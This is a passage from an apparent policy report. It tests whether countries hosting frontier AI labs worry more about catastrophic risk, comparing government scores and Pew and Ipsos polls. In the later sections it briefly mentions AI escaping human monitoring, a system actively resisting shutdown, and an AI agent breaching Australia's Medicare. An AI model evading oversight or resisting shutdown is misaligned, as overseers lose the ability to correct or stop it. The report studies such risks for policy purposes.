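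Summit texts are compromises, so this one can't be attributed to France alone. But France chose the agenda and used the summit to promote investment in its AI sector, with President Macron announcing €109 billion of private investment. His government also gave safety some attention. Ten days before the summit, it created a national institute for evaluating AI, which brings together existing agencies under the office responsible for defence and national security. France gets half a point for the institute and a generous half point for naming the risk, since the institute's remit includes systemic risks to national security.

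France breaks the pattern if Mistral counts as a frontier lab, because France is then a host country that plays down the risk. Under the definition of a host country given at the start of this report, France isn't one, and its low score is what the claim predicts. France is still a problem for the graded version of the claim, in which concern rises with closeness to the frontier, because it is closer than Japan or Singapore but scores the same.

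Hosting Mistral may have made the French government less willing to regulate AI. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act and asked for codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, argued publicly against the draft rules. This fits the explanation based on jobs, revenue and lobbying, although Italy took the same position without a lab of comparable importance.

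France lost most of that argument. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control and help with weapons. This threshold is a tenth of California's and South Korea's. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw such a model. If France gets credit for the Act, its score rises from 1 to 3, the highest of any national government. But the same law applies in Estonia and Portugal, which have no lab near the frontier, so it can't be evidence that hosting labs makes a country worry more.

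| Government | Names catastrophic risk | Binding duties on the most capable models | Funds a body that tests for it | Accepts limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | ½: convened the Singapore Consensus | 0: voluntary frameworks | ½: small university-based institute | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | ½: institute studies the dangers of advanced AI | 0: AI bill lapsed | ½: C$50 million over five years, largely for research | 0 | 1 |
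| Australia | 1: 2024 paper names catastrophic harm and loss of control | 0: six duties promised, no bill | ½: institute has begun testing | 0 | 1½ |
| France, national policy only | ½: national security remit of its institute | 0: opposed EU rules in 2023 | ½: network of existing agencies | 0 | 1 |
| France, with EU law | 1: AI Act and its code of practice | 1: AI Act | ½ | ½: Commission can withdraw a model | 3 |

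### Closeness can mean almost anything

Each exception fits the pattern only under a different definition of closeness to the frontier. Singapore is close because researchers meet there, Canada because AI pioneers live there, and Australia because an AI agent hacked it. But India hosted a summit, Japan has an Anthropic office and a cooperation agreement with the company, and South Korea makes the memory chips, so by similar reasoning they are close too. Closeness then no longer predicts which countries in the comparison worry more, because all of them are close.

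A fair test keeps the same definition of a host, whatever the result. The four new countries are all non-hosts under the original definition. Adding them makes ten countries in total, which gives 120 possible groups of three. The table shows how many of these groups score at least as high as the United States, Britain and China together.

| Way of counting | Hosts' total | Groups that do at least as well |
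|---|---|---|
| As scored | 6½ | 3 of 120 |
| All countries, documents up to February 2026 | 5½ | 7 of 120 |
| Australia's promised law in force | 6½ | 7 of 120 |
| France credited with EU law | 6½ | 18 of 120 |
| France credited with EU law and the United States with California's | 8 | 5 of 120 |

The hosts do better here than in the six-country comparison, where 2 of 20 groups matched them. This is a little surprising, because Singapore, Canada and Australia were added to the list for looking like exceptions. They stand out for what their scientists, diplomats and voters have done, but their governments haven't yet passed the laws or spent the money that would put them ahead of the hosts.

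The odds still make the claim look somewhat stronger than it is, since a scorer who knows which countries have labs may give them the benefit of the doubt on half points. The odds also depend on counting Britain as a host. Without it, the United States and China total 4 points, and 7 of the 45 possible pairs of countries score at least as high.

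## What else could explain the differences between countries?

Countries that host frontier labs differ from other countries in many other ways, and some of these differences could explain public worry or government policy on their own. We can only tell a rival explanation apart from the proximity claim if the two lead to different predictions. Most of the evidence concerns general unease about AI rather than catastrophic risk.

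The most useful source is the Pew Research Center's 2025 poll of 25 countries, which Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) describe in *How People Around the World View AI*. Pew didn't poll China, so the United States and Britain are the only countries in the poll that host frontier labs. The table also includes a similar question on trust from Ipsos' 2025 AI Monitor, which Stanford HAI reproduces. All figures are percentages.

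| Country | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) | Have heard a lot about AI (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 44 | 31 | 47 |
| Britain | 39 | 57 | 39 | 41 |
| Japan | 28 | 41 | 32 | 53 |
| South Korea | 16 | 55 | 46 | 21 |
| India | 19 | 89 | 65 | 14 |
| Canada | 45 | 64 | 40 | 41 |
| Australia | 49 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
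| France | 35 | 47 | 42 | 52 |

### Growth and discontent

In a country that became rich within living memory, people may associate new technology with better lives. People who are dissatisfied with the status quo may also welcome almost any change, an argument Ipsos made about enthusiasm for AI in its AI Monitor for 2026. If growth explains the differences, a fast-growing country should be enthusiastic about AI whether or not it has frontier labs.

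China fits this explanation better than it fits the claim that hosting frontier labs makes a country worry more. In the 2025 Ipsos poll, respondents in China, which has frontier labs, and Indonesia, which does not, were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country were nervous about them.

National income explains little by itself. In Pew's poll, an average of 36% of respondents are mainly concerned in the 16 countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, compared with 32% in the other nine. The United States is at 50% and South Korea at 16%, though both are rich, while Brazil, a middle-income country, is at 48%.

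The experience of economic growth is a slightly better explanation. Pew found that older people were more worried about AI than younger ones in most countries, but found no significant age gap in South Korea, India, Indonesia or Turkey, where many older people have seen living standards rise quickly. However, there was also no significant gap in Kenya or Nigeria, and Japan is a clear exception. Many Japanese people over 50 remember the boom years, yet 38% of that age group were mainly concerned, compared with 14% of those under 35.

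Dissatisfaction is a weaker explanation, because dissatisfied countries seem to include both ones that are enthusiastic about AI and ones that fear it. At the start of 2026, 69% of Americans were dissatisfied with how things were going in their country (Pew Research Center, 2026), and Americans are among the people most worried about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes American pessimism to distrust and the belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, reports from another Ipsos poll that 85% of people in both France and South Korea called 2025 a bad year for their country. Yet the French were about twice as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI.

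Growth may help explain why people in much of Asia are excited about AI, but it doesn't explain worry about losing control of AI. Indonesians were much more likely than Americans or Britons to see an escaped AI defence system as a real threat.

### Trust in the regulator

People who expect their government to keep AI in check have less reason to worry about it, but distrust of government could also reduce worry. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes how people may welcome AI either because they trust institutions to manage it or because they see it as a replacement for officials they distrust. If the first reason dominates, worry should be highest where trust is lowest, regardless of where the labs are.

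In Pew's poll of 25 countries, the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI tends to be lower where more people trust their own country to regulate it. The correlation is −0.51, so trust accounts for about a quarter of the variation in concern. If there were no link, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Without India, which has by far the highest trust, the correlation weakens to −0.42. *'Anglosphere' most nervous about rise of AI, global survey finds* (Booth, 2025) reports a similar link in Ipsos' data.

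Trust in regulation doesn't explain the difference between Japan and the United States. Slightly fewer Japanese than Americans trust their own country to regulate AI, but the share who are mainly concerned about AI is 22 points lower in Japan.

The levels of trust are also uncertain. Pew found that 64% of Canadians trusted their country to regulate AI, while Ipsos found 40%, and the two polls differed by 18 points for Britain. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively" and Ipsos about regulating it "responsibly", and they recruited respondents differently. But among the five countries that appear in both polls and the main comparison, both ranked India first and the United States and Japan last.

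It is also hard to tell whether low trust in regulators makes people worry about AI or worry lowers their trust. In South Korea, 66% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 40% of those who were mainly concerned. Trust also differs by party: in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. If trust drives worry, a change of government should change which voters are worried, even though the labs stay where they are. Polls before and after an election could test this.

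Trust in the United States to regulate AI predicts concern about AI slightly better than trust in one's own government does. Among the 24 other countries, those with more of this trust tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned (the correlation is −0.58). In India 64% trust the United States to regulate AI, and in South Korea 58%, compared with 41% in Japan and 37% in Britain. Some people in countries without frontier labs may be calm because they think the United States will deal with the danger. But Pew also found that people who like the United States in general are more likely to trust it on AI, so the question may partly measure goodwill.

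Trust in government doesn't explain worry about catastrophe. In Ipsos' 2025 poll of 30 countries, trust in the government to regulate AI sensibly was highest in Singapore (81%), Indonesia (76%), Malaysia (73%) and Thailand (70%). Yet people in all four were more likely than people in the United States or Britain, where trust was lowest or close to it, to fear an AI defence system escaping human control.

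### An ageing workforce

Japan's population has been shrinking for well over a decade, and many employers struggle to fill jobs. People in a country short of workers might see AI as help rather than competition, and so worry less about it even if the country hosted a frontier lab. If so, people in South Korea, which has one of the lowest birth rates in the world, should also worry less, and people in India, which has a young population, should worry more.

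Japanese people do worry less about jobs. In Ipsos' 2024 poll, they were the least likely of the six countries' respondents to expect AI to destroy many jobs. Stanford HAI also reports that more than 60% of respondents in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% of Americans expected the opposite. But more than 60% also expected a net gain in India, Mexico and Nigeria, which aren't short of young workers. The chart next to these figures in Stanford HAI's report covers a different question, so readers can't check the figure for each country.

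Age doesn't explain why Americans are more worried than Japanese people. Older people in Japan are much more worried than younger ones, so the country's older population raises its national figure. If 45% of Japanese adults were over 50, roughly the American share, about 25% of Japanese adults would be mainly concerned instead of 28%. Americans are also more worried at every age, and the gap is widest among adults under 50. Between the ages of 35 and 49, 48% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of Japanese people.

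Labour shortages may explain why Japanese people are relaxed about AI's effect on jobs, but there is little sign that they affect anything else, and no obvious reason why they should make anyone less afraid of a rogue AI. If a shortage of workers made people keen on AI, employers should be preparing their staff to use it. But in a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, workers in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least support from their employers for learning about AI.

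### Knowing about AI and using it

People who know more about AI, or use it every day, may find it less frightening. Pew found that in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Countries where more people have heard a lot about AI should therefore be calmer about it, whether or not they have labs.

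Across countries the opposite is true, if anything. Among the 25 countries Pew surveyed, those where more people have heard a lot about AI also tend to have more people who are mainly concerned about it (the correlation is +0.36), though a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The most likely reason for the reversal is that people in richer countries have heard more about AI (the correlation with national income is 0.81), and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. A pattern among the people of one country can disappear or reverse when we compare national averages.

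Japan is again the hardest case to explain. The Japanese public's low concern can't come from ignorance, because 53% have heard a lot about AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. In India, fewer than half have heard even a little, so many Indians probably have no settled opinion.

AI use at work differs more clearly between countries. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of workers in India and China said they used AI regularly, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. But Stanford HAI warns that the survey ran online and overrepresented young, urban and educated people in some emerging economies. Familiarity with AI seems to make individuals more enthusiastic about it, but it doesn't explain the differences between countries.

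### The English-speaking world

Many of the arguments about AI catastrophe came from a small English-speaking community. The forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opened in the United States in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, both before DeepMind (2010) and OpenAI (2015). Funders later joined this community, including Open Philanthropy, which gave large sums to AI safety research and, in 2017, $30 million to OpenAI. The same network may therefore have encouraged both the worry and some of the labs, without either causing the other.

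If speaking English explains the difference, English-speaking countries without labs should be as worried as the United States and Britain, and hosts that don't speak English should be less worried. In Pew's poll, Canada and Australia average 47%, slightly above the 44.5% average of the two hosts. The four English-speaking countries together average 46%, compared with 33% for the other 21. Of the 12,650 possible groups of four countries, 66 (about one in 190) average at least as high as the English-speaking four. Of the 300 possible pairs, 21 (about one in 14) average at least as high as the two hosts, counting the hosts themselves. Speaking English predicts general unease much better than hosting labs does.

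Ipsos had already found that Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons were more nervous and less excited about AI than other people, so this comparison is only partly an independent test. The result also depends on counting only countries where most people speak English at home. Kenya, Nigeria and India, which use English in government and much of their press, have figures of 31%, 24% and 19%. A shared language may matter less than shared newspapers, films and politics.

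AI safety networks themselves can't have made half of Australians worry about AI, since few Australians have heard of them. They are more likely to have influenced researchers and officials. But in AI Impacts' survey, researchers who studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than those who studied in North America, which counts against safety networks as an explanation for the differences among researchers.

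Among governments, hosting frontier labs predicts policy better than speaking English does. On the four-part document test, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia total 6½ points. Of the 210 possible groups of four from the ten national governments scored so far, 70 do at least as well, so the English-speaking group's score is not unusual. Only 3 of the 120 possible groups of three governments matched the hosts. English-speaking publics seem to be uneasy about AI for reasons that have little to do with labs, while governments that host labs do somewhat more about AI risk.

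### Alliances and summits

Governments often copy their allies, as Japan and South Korea did when they modelled their AI safety institutes on Britain's. If copying explains the differences between countries, policies should change around the time of summits, even if the views of the public and researchers stay the same.

The institutes' network is good evidence for this. When it first met in November 2024, its members were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. China wasn't a member, although its models were much better than Kenya's. All six American allies on the document test (Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea) earned at least half a point for testing, while India, which isn't an ally, earned none.

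Alliances explain why similar institutes opened within about a year of one another, but not how much each government did afterwards. The US government lost much of its interest in AI safety in early 2025, yet its ally Japan announced at the end of that year that it would double its institute's staff. Alliances also don't explain why South Korea imposed binding duties on the largest models when neither the US nor the UK had any.

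International politics can also affect what the public thinks. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries on support for military AI. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because some of them think their country needs dangerous weapons if its enemies have them. This is another reason to be careful with Ipsos' question about an escaped AI defence system, since people in two countries could give the same answer even if one public wants to ban such systems and the other wants to build them first.

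### The wish to catch up

A government whose companies trail the leaders may play down the dangers of AI because it fears falling further behind. Japan wants to be the easiest place in the world to develop AI, South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, and India's guidelines put innovation before restraint. All three positions suit countries that are behind. Under this explanation, distance from the frontier affects how much a government worries about AI only if the country is trying to catch up.

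Some polling fits the idea that countries trying to catch up in AI put more weight on innovation. Ipsos and Google asked people whether it was more important to use AI to advance science, medicine and other fields, or to use regulation to protect industries that AI might harm. In South Korea 70% chose innovation, as did 67% in Japan, compared with 54% in Britain and 53% in the United States. Only 46% chose it in India, so the Indian public may not share its government's wish to catch up. The question is about protecting industries rather than preventing disasters, so it measures support for industrial policy better than concern about safety.

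The United States and China are harder to explain. The United States leads, yet its federal government, like those of Japan and India, refuses to limit development. China has been behind throughout, and its official documents discuss loss of control more each year. South Korea has the most openly competitive aim of the three comparison countries and also the strictest national law on large models. Ambition seems to affect the tone of a government's documents more than its actions.

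### Culture

Cultural explanations often start from Japan, where people supposedly feel at ease with robots because Shinto, the country's traditional religion, recognises spirits in natural objects, and because popular fiction is full of friendly machines. Psychologists have a more general theory that people in some cultures tend to see themselves as independent individuals, while people in others tend to see themselves as connected to the people and things around them. The second group may want to get along with AI rather than control it. If so, differences between countries should last even as labs open and close, and emigrants should keep some of their old attitudes.

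*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) compares European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people in two surveys. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it than European Americans did. African Americans resembled both groups, as the researchers had predicted from earlier work on how African Americans view the self. The surveys are evidence about the kind of AI people want, and someone who doesn't mind an AI system acting independently in the home may still fear one that nobody can switch off.

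In behavioural experiments published in 2025, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people in Japan and the United States play economic games with human and AI partners. Americans took advantage of a cooperative AI more often than of a cooperative human, while Japanese players treated the two about equally. The games show how people treat a machine, but they don't directly measure whether people fear one.

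Other research casts doubt on Japan's supposed love of robots. In a 2007 study by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, 467 people in seven countries answered a questionnaire about their negative attitudes to robots. The Japanese weren't especially positive, and the Americans were the least negative. In a more recent survey by Ipsos and Google, very few Japanese respondents were extremely excited about AI companions, and 18% said they didn't know, nearly double the average. The broader theory has critics as well. In 1999 Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka reviewed studies comparing Japan and the United States and found that nearly all of them failed to show the Japanese to be more collectivist.

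Small, uneven samples are a common problem in this field. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) compares 246 people in the United States, 205 in China, 228 in Germany and 150 in Australia. With samples of this size, researchers could easily miss a difference between Americans and Chinese smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, and many real differences are that small. Two-thirds of the Chinese sample is also under 35, compared with 30% of the American sample, so a gap between the two could reflect age rather than culture.

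Flanders and Nungsari used a much larger sample of 40,960 people in 24 countries, from provisional data in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. They sorted people into eleven groups by their values, leaving out their opinions of AI, then compared the share of each group that thought AI was good for humanity. The share ranged from 49.1% to 62.2%. The 13-point gap is real but modest, and most of the variation was between people in the same group. The best predictor of a person's view of AI was optimism about science and technology in general, which was among the leading predictors in every country.

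The same value could also be linked to opposite views of AI in different groups. Secular people were more favourable to AI in one of the groups, but possibly less favourable in another, made up of people who trust institutions and join civic organisations. If this holds up, no single cultural trait will reliably predict how countries rank. The study hasn't been peer reviewed, and "good for humanity" covers far more than catastrophic risk.

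Comparing ethnic groups within the United States keeps the labs, laws and newspapers constant. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI reports, 44% of white Americans thought federal regulation of AI wouldn't go far enough, compared with 37% of Asian Americans, 36% of Hispanic Americans and 32% of Black Americans. The lower share is therefore not specific to people with Asian backgrounds, and these groups also differ in income, education and politics. Culture probably explains some of how people want AI to behave, but nobody has shown that it explains how much countries worry about catastrophe.

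### Why six countries can't settle it

The rival causes overlap so much that comparing six countries isn't enough to separate them. The table shows which countries have some of the characteristics discussed so far.

| Characteristic | United States | Britain | China | Japan | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a frontier lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| English is the main language | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
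| High-income economy in 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The United States or a treaty ally | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shrinking population | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rows for income and alliances are identical, so no result from these six countries could show which of the two was responsible. The rows for hosting and language differ only in China. Pew's 2025 poll and Ipsos' question about AI defence systems did not cover China, and among the other five countries, those that host a frontier lab are the same ones that speak English. Any lead for the United States and Britain in those polls therefore supports both explanations equally.

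With only six countries, statistical controls can't rule out other explanations. A regression, which estimates the separate contribution of several characteristics, will fit six countries perfectly if it includes five independent characteristics, even if all five are irrelevant. There are also only 31 ways to divide six countries into two groups, so someone who tries a dozen characteristics, with a few definitions of each, will probably find one that matches the ranking, whatever the ranking is.

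Adding countries to the comparison helps if they separate factors that otherwise occur together. Canada and Australia are English-speaking but don't host frontier labs, so they are very informative about general unease. A non-English-speaking host with a free press and regular polling would be even more useful, but France is the only possible example.

### Designs that could do better

Researchers could start by using individual answers instead of national averages. A multilevel model, which treats people as members of countries, estimates both what makes individuals worry and what remains different between countries once their populations have been made comparable. In simple form:

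worry of person *i* in country *j* = *a* + *b* × (that person's age, trust, use of AI and so on) + *c* × (whether country *j* hosts a frontier lab) + *u*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *u*ⱼ is everything else particular to the country, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else particular to the person. The proximity claim predicts that *c* is above zero. The model would show, for example, whether Japan and the United States would differ more if their populations were the same age, and whether awareness of AI reduces worry once national income is taken into account.

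Interviewing more people wouldn't make *c* much more precise, because its precision depends mostly on the number of countries. In Pew's poll, the share of people who are mainly concerned has a standard deviation of nearly 10 points across countries. With three hosts among 25 countries, hosting would have to raise that share by about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance, even with a million respondents in each country. If individual characteristics explained half of that standard deviation, the threshold would fall to about six points. This lower threshold is the method's main benefit, but it still leaves a wide range of real effects too small to detect.

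Jungherr and colleagues' survey on military AI is a good template for one on catastrophic risk. They published their plan before Ipsos collected the data in January 2026, so they couldn't choose their hypotheses to suit the results. They used multilevel models and asked about six uses of military AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. Their nine countries include all three hosts and Taiwan, which is central to the chip industry but has no frontier lab. The same design with six questions about catastrophic risk would be far more useful than another poll on whether AI makes people nervous. Respondents could rate the risks of AI misuse and loss of control separately, each over one year and over thirty.

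*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, was almost absent from them. About 28% of the studies covered the United States, compared with 6% for Japan and 5.6% each for India and South Korea. Only 10.4% compared several countries, and 12.4% used survey experiments. If studies that compared countries were as likely as the others to use survey experiments, about three of the 251 would have done both.

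Before its experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked participants to rate on seven-point scales whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society, how predictable its consequences were, whether it needed regulation, and whether their country should cooperate with others even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. With answers like these from each person, researchers could check whether worried people in Japan or India want international limits as much as worried Americans do, which national averages can't show.

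Comparing regions within one country avoids the overlaps, since the regions share a government, an alliance and usually a language. The 2025 American survey covered all 50 states. If living near labs raised concern, Californians should have been more concerned than other Americans, but 39% of them thought federal regulation wouldn't go far enough, slightly below the national 41%. The share was highest, at 48%, in Washington, which has a large technology industry, and Missouri, which doesn't. The question was about regulation in general, and a state is a crude measure of closeness, but this is a better test of whether living near labs raises concern than any comparison of the United States with Japan.

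An experiment could go further by changing how close people think their country is to the AI frontier. Researchers could randomly show South Koreans one of two true statements, that their country produced the third-highest number of notable AI models in 2025 or that none of its labs is at the frontier, and then ask how likely a catastrophic loss of control over AI is. If the first group worried more, perceived closeness would matter even with wealth, language and culture held constant. Repeating the experiment in Japan, India, Canada and France would show whether the effect holds elsewhere. A few thousand people in each country would be enough to detect a difference of about five points.

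## What does the evidence imply for Asia?

Asian governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety before anyone runs the studies that could show why some countries worry more than others. Concern may come from hosting labs, from allies, summits and training, or from being harmed by AI, as in Australia after the Medicare breach. These explanations lead to different forecasts for the next few years.

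If hosting drives concern, policy on loss of control should appear in South Korea as its models improve, because its national programme has the best chance of producing a model near the frontier. Policy in Japan, India and Indonesia should change little. According to the prime minister's office (首相官邸, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026), the July 2026 draft of Japan's second basic AI plan directs public and private money to AI for particular industries and for robots, so the plan could succeed without bringing any Japanese company near the frontier.

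If governments learn concern about catastrophic AI risk from one another, that concern should rise around diplomatic events. Japan wants to host an AI summit soon, and Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027. Participating governments should set up more institutes and training courses after such events, regardless of which models their countries have, and lose interest when diplomats turn to other topics.

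If harm drives concern, governments whose own systems are attacked should respond more strongly than neighbours that only read about the attacks. Researchers could already test this by grouping the organisations OpenAI has notified by country and checking whether those countries' governments later proposed stricter rules.

### Japan changed its tone in 2026

Japan is an early test, because its government became more concerned in a year when no Japanese lab reached the frontier. In February, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the New Delhi summit that "trustworthiness" was the key to using AI for economic growth (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

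Then Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do. On 12 May Takaichi ordered cybersecurity measures in response (Jiji Press, *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*, 2026). Two days later she called the search for vulnerabilities a "race against time" (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, 2026). In July she promised to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute and to revise the AI law so that the government could evaluate powerful models itself.

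On 9 November, at an online meeting hosted by France, Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi named loss of control as a security challenge alongside cyberattacks. She said that both cross borders, so governments have to cooperate. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces her statement and explains loss of control as AI getting around human monitoring and shutdown mechanisms and becoming extremely hard to bring back under control.

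Hosting can't explain this change. The threat to Japan's own infrastructure probably prompted it, since the May orders came months before the French meeting. The later wording may have come from diplomacy. G7 ministers had discussed frontier AI on 20 October, and the chair's statement left open the option of a high-level expert group (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

Japan was responding to a threat, though, and hadn't yet suffered an attack by Mythos. If being threatened counts as being affected, the explanation becomes too easy to satisfy, because Mythos threatened every country that uses common software. The explanation is then testable only if it predicts which governments will act, for example those that would lose the most if their power grids or banks failed.

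Japan's new concern also had limits. Japan declined to join the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which came out of the French meeting. Its signatories declared that frontier models cross borders "in their development, deployment and impact". Takaichi had just made much the same point, so Japan evidently objected to something else. Chief cabinet secretary Minoru Kihara said only that the government was still considering its response and shouldn't prejudge any particular approach.

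A scorer could now raise Japan's mark for naming catastrophic risk from half a point to a full point, giving it a total of 1½, the same as the American federal government. A stricter scorer would keep the half point, because Takaichi mentioned loss of control only briefly, as India's guidelines do. The higher mark would increase the number of three-government groups that match or beat the hosts from 3 to 4, out of 120 possible groups.

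### Countries that import models can still be harmed by them

A dangerous AI system can harm people outside the country where it was built. For example, someone could use an American model to attack a bank in Jakarta. The damage would depend on how quickly the bank repaired its software, and an Indonesian frontier lab would help only if it made the repairs faster.

Importing countries may also get less help fixing software flaws. When a lab's model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the lab can warn the program's maker, and the fix protects users everywhere. But nobody abroad is likely to check a tax website that a local contractor built for an Indonesian province.

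Biological misuse spreads harm in another way, because a pathogen designed with a model in one country could infect people in all the others. Disease surveillance, hospitals and vaccine supplies would determine how many people died, and a government can improve those without any influence over the labs. It can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

Countries that import AI have the least influence over loss of control, since the decisions that matter are about training, but they could still end up hosting a system that is out of control. AI Safety Asia (2026), a regional organisation, describes a discussion it co-hosted in New Delhi that considered an autonomous system operating in one country, hosted in another and affecting a third. It thinks diplomats already know how to cooperate in a crisis, and that the main thing missing is working channels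 between the people who test AI in each country.

AI Safety Asia also argues that AI amplifies existing kinds of crisis rather than creating entirely new ones. This is convincing for cyberattacks and deepfakes, but less so for a system that actively resists being shut down, because emergency plans for computer viruses assume that the virus won't change its strategy in response to the plan.

Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but countries that import AI might still want arrangements of their own. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (Jakarta Post), Phar and Li (2026) argue that the hotline will help the superpowers manage their crises but won't spare Southeast Asia the "collateral damage" of frontier technology.

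Countries that import AI also tend to hear about dangers later. AISI tests some models before release, while Australia heard about the Medicare breach long after it happened. Officials in Jakarta or New Delhi may seem unconcerned because nobody has warned them. If so, requiring labs to report incidents to affected countries would do more than a campaign to raise awareness.

### What Asian officials mean by AI risk

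The Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore, took place from 29 to 31 May 2026. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat* reports that a panel on strategic stability, a subject that usually centres on nuclear weapons, spent most of its time on AI. Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's rocket force, warned that AI speeds up decisions until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough".

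This route to catastrophe does not require a frontier model. An AI system could work as intended and still help start a nuclear war if commanders had only seconds to judge its warning of an attack. The panel's concern about AI in war therefore overlaps only partly with the frontier labs' concern about systems that escape control. The meeting produced no commitments. The officers quoted came from Pakistan, the Netherlands and China, so the panel is weak evidence about opinion in Japan, South Korea, India or Southeast Asia.

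Singapore's officials have come closer to the labs' concerns. In July a defence official warned that technology was becoming an "actor in its own right", according to CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026), and the country prepared to host the first ASEAN cyber exercise. In September Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called at the United Nations for common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026), though Singapore's own policy remains voluntary.

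ASEAN's joint documents focus on the use of AI. On 15 November its leaders adopted a declaration on AI for small businesses, which covers affordable tools, internet connections, training and local languages. It also asks member states to strengthen voluntary rules on matters such as transparency, cybersecurity and human oversight, according to ANI's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. A Philippine trade official said in September that AI agreements among members usually involve economic and technical cooperation, such as teaching workers new skills (SunStar, *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing*, 2026).

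ASEAN's partners have also mostly offered help with practical uses of AI. China and ASEAN named 2027 their Year of AI cooperation. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) gives examples of their joint work, such as a bilingual system for detecting disease along the Vietnamese border and AI tools for farmers in Laos and Cambodia. India and ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly in disaster management, including early warning, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026).

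Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026) reports that Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi announced an AI Safety and Security Partnership with ASEAN on 17 November to deal with new vulnerabilities from rapid progress in AI. But according to a summary by the Japanese prime minister's office, translated in 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), the programmes ASEAN's leaders praised by name included Japan's initiative for developing AI together, youth exchanges and scholarships, but not the new partnership. The omission is weak evidence of indifference, because the partnership had only just begun.

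The ASEAN AI Safety Network, which will have its secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, may be the body best placed to take up catastrophic risk. It is meant to help members build skills, prepare regulation and put safeguards in place, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). That could mean teaching regulators to spot deepfakes, or how a frontier model might evade its developers. If governments learn concern from one another, the choice of courses could strongly affect how much they worry about catastrophic risk.

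### Are access, jobs, fraud and language the right priorities?

A minister in Southeast Asia could defend these priorities by pointing to existing harm. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. ASEAN and the United States adopted principles against online scams in November, according to Head Topics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*.

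People are also adopting AI faster than schools and regulators can prepare them for it. In Vietnam, almost 90% of students use generative AI but only about a quarter have had formal training, according to research for the ASEAN Foundation reported in *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026). A ministry can address this gap with its own budget and staff, but it has little influence over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

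A rough calculation shows why influence matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that Indonesia could reduce this chance by a millionth of its size. That would save, in expectation, about 28 of Indonesia's roughly 280 million people, or about 800 people worldwide. Officials who care mainly about Indonesians could reasonably spend their money on clean water or catching scammers instead.

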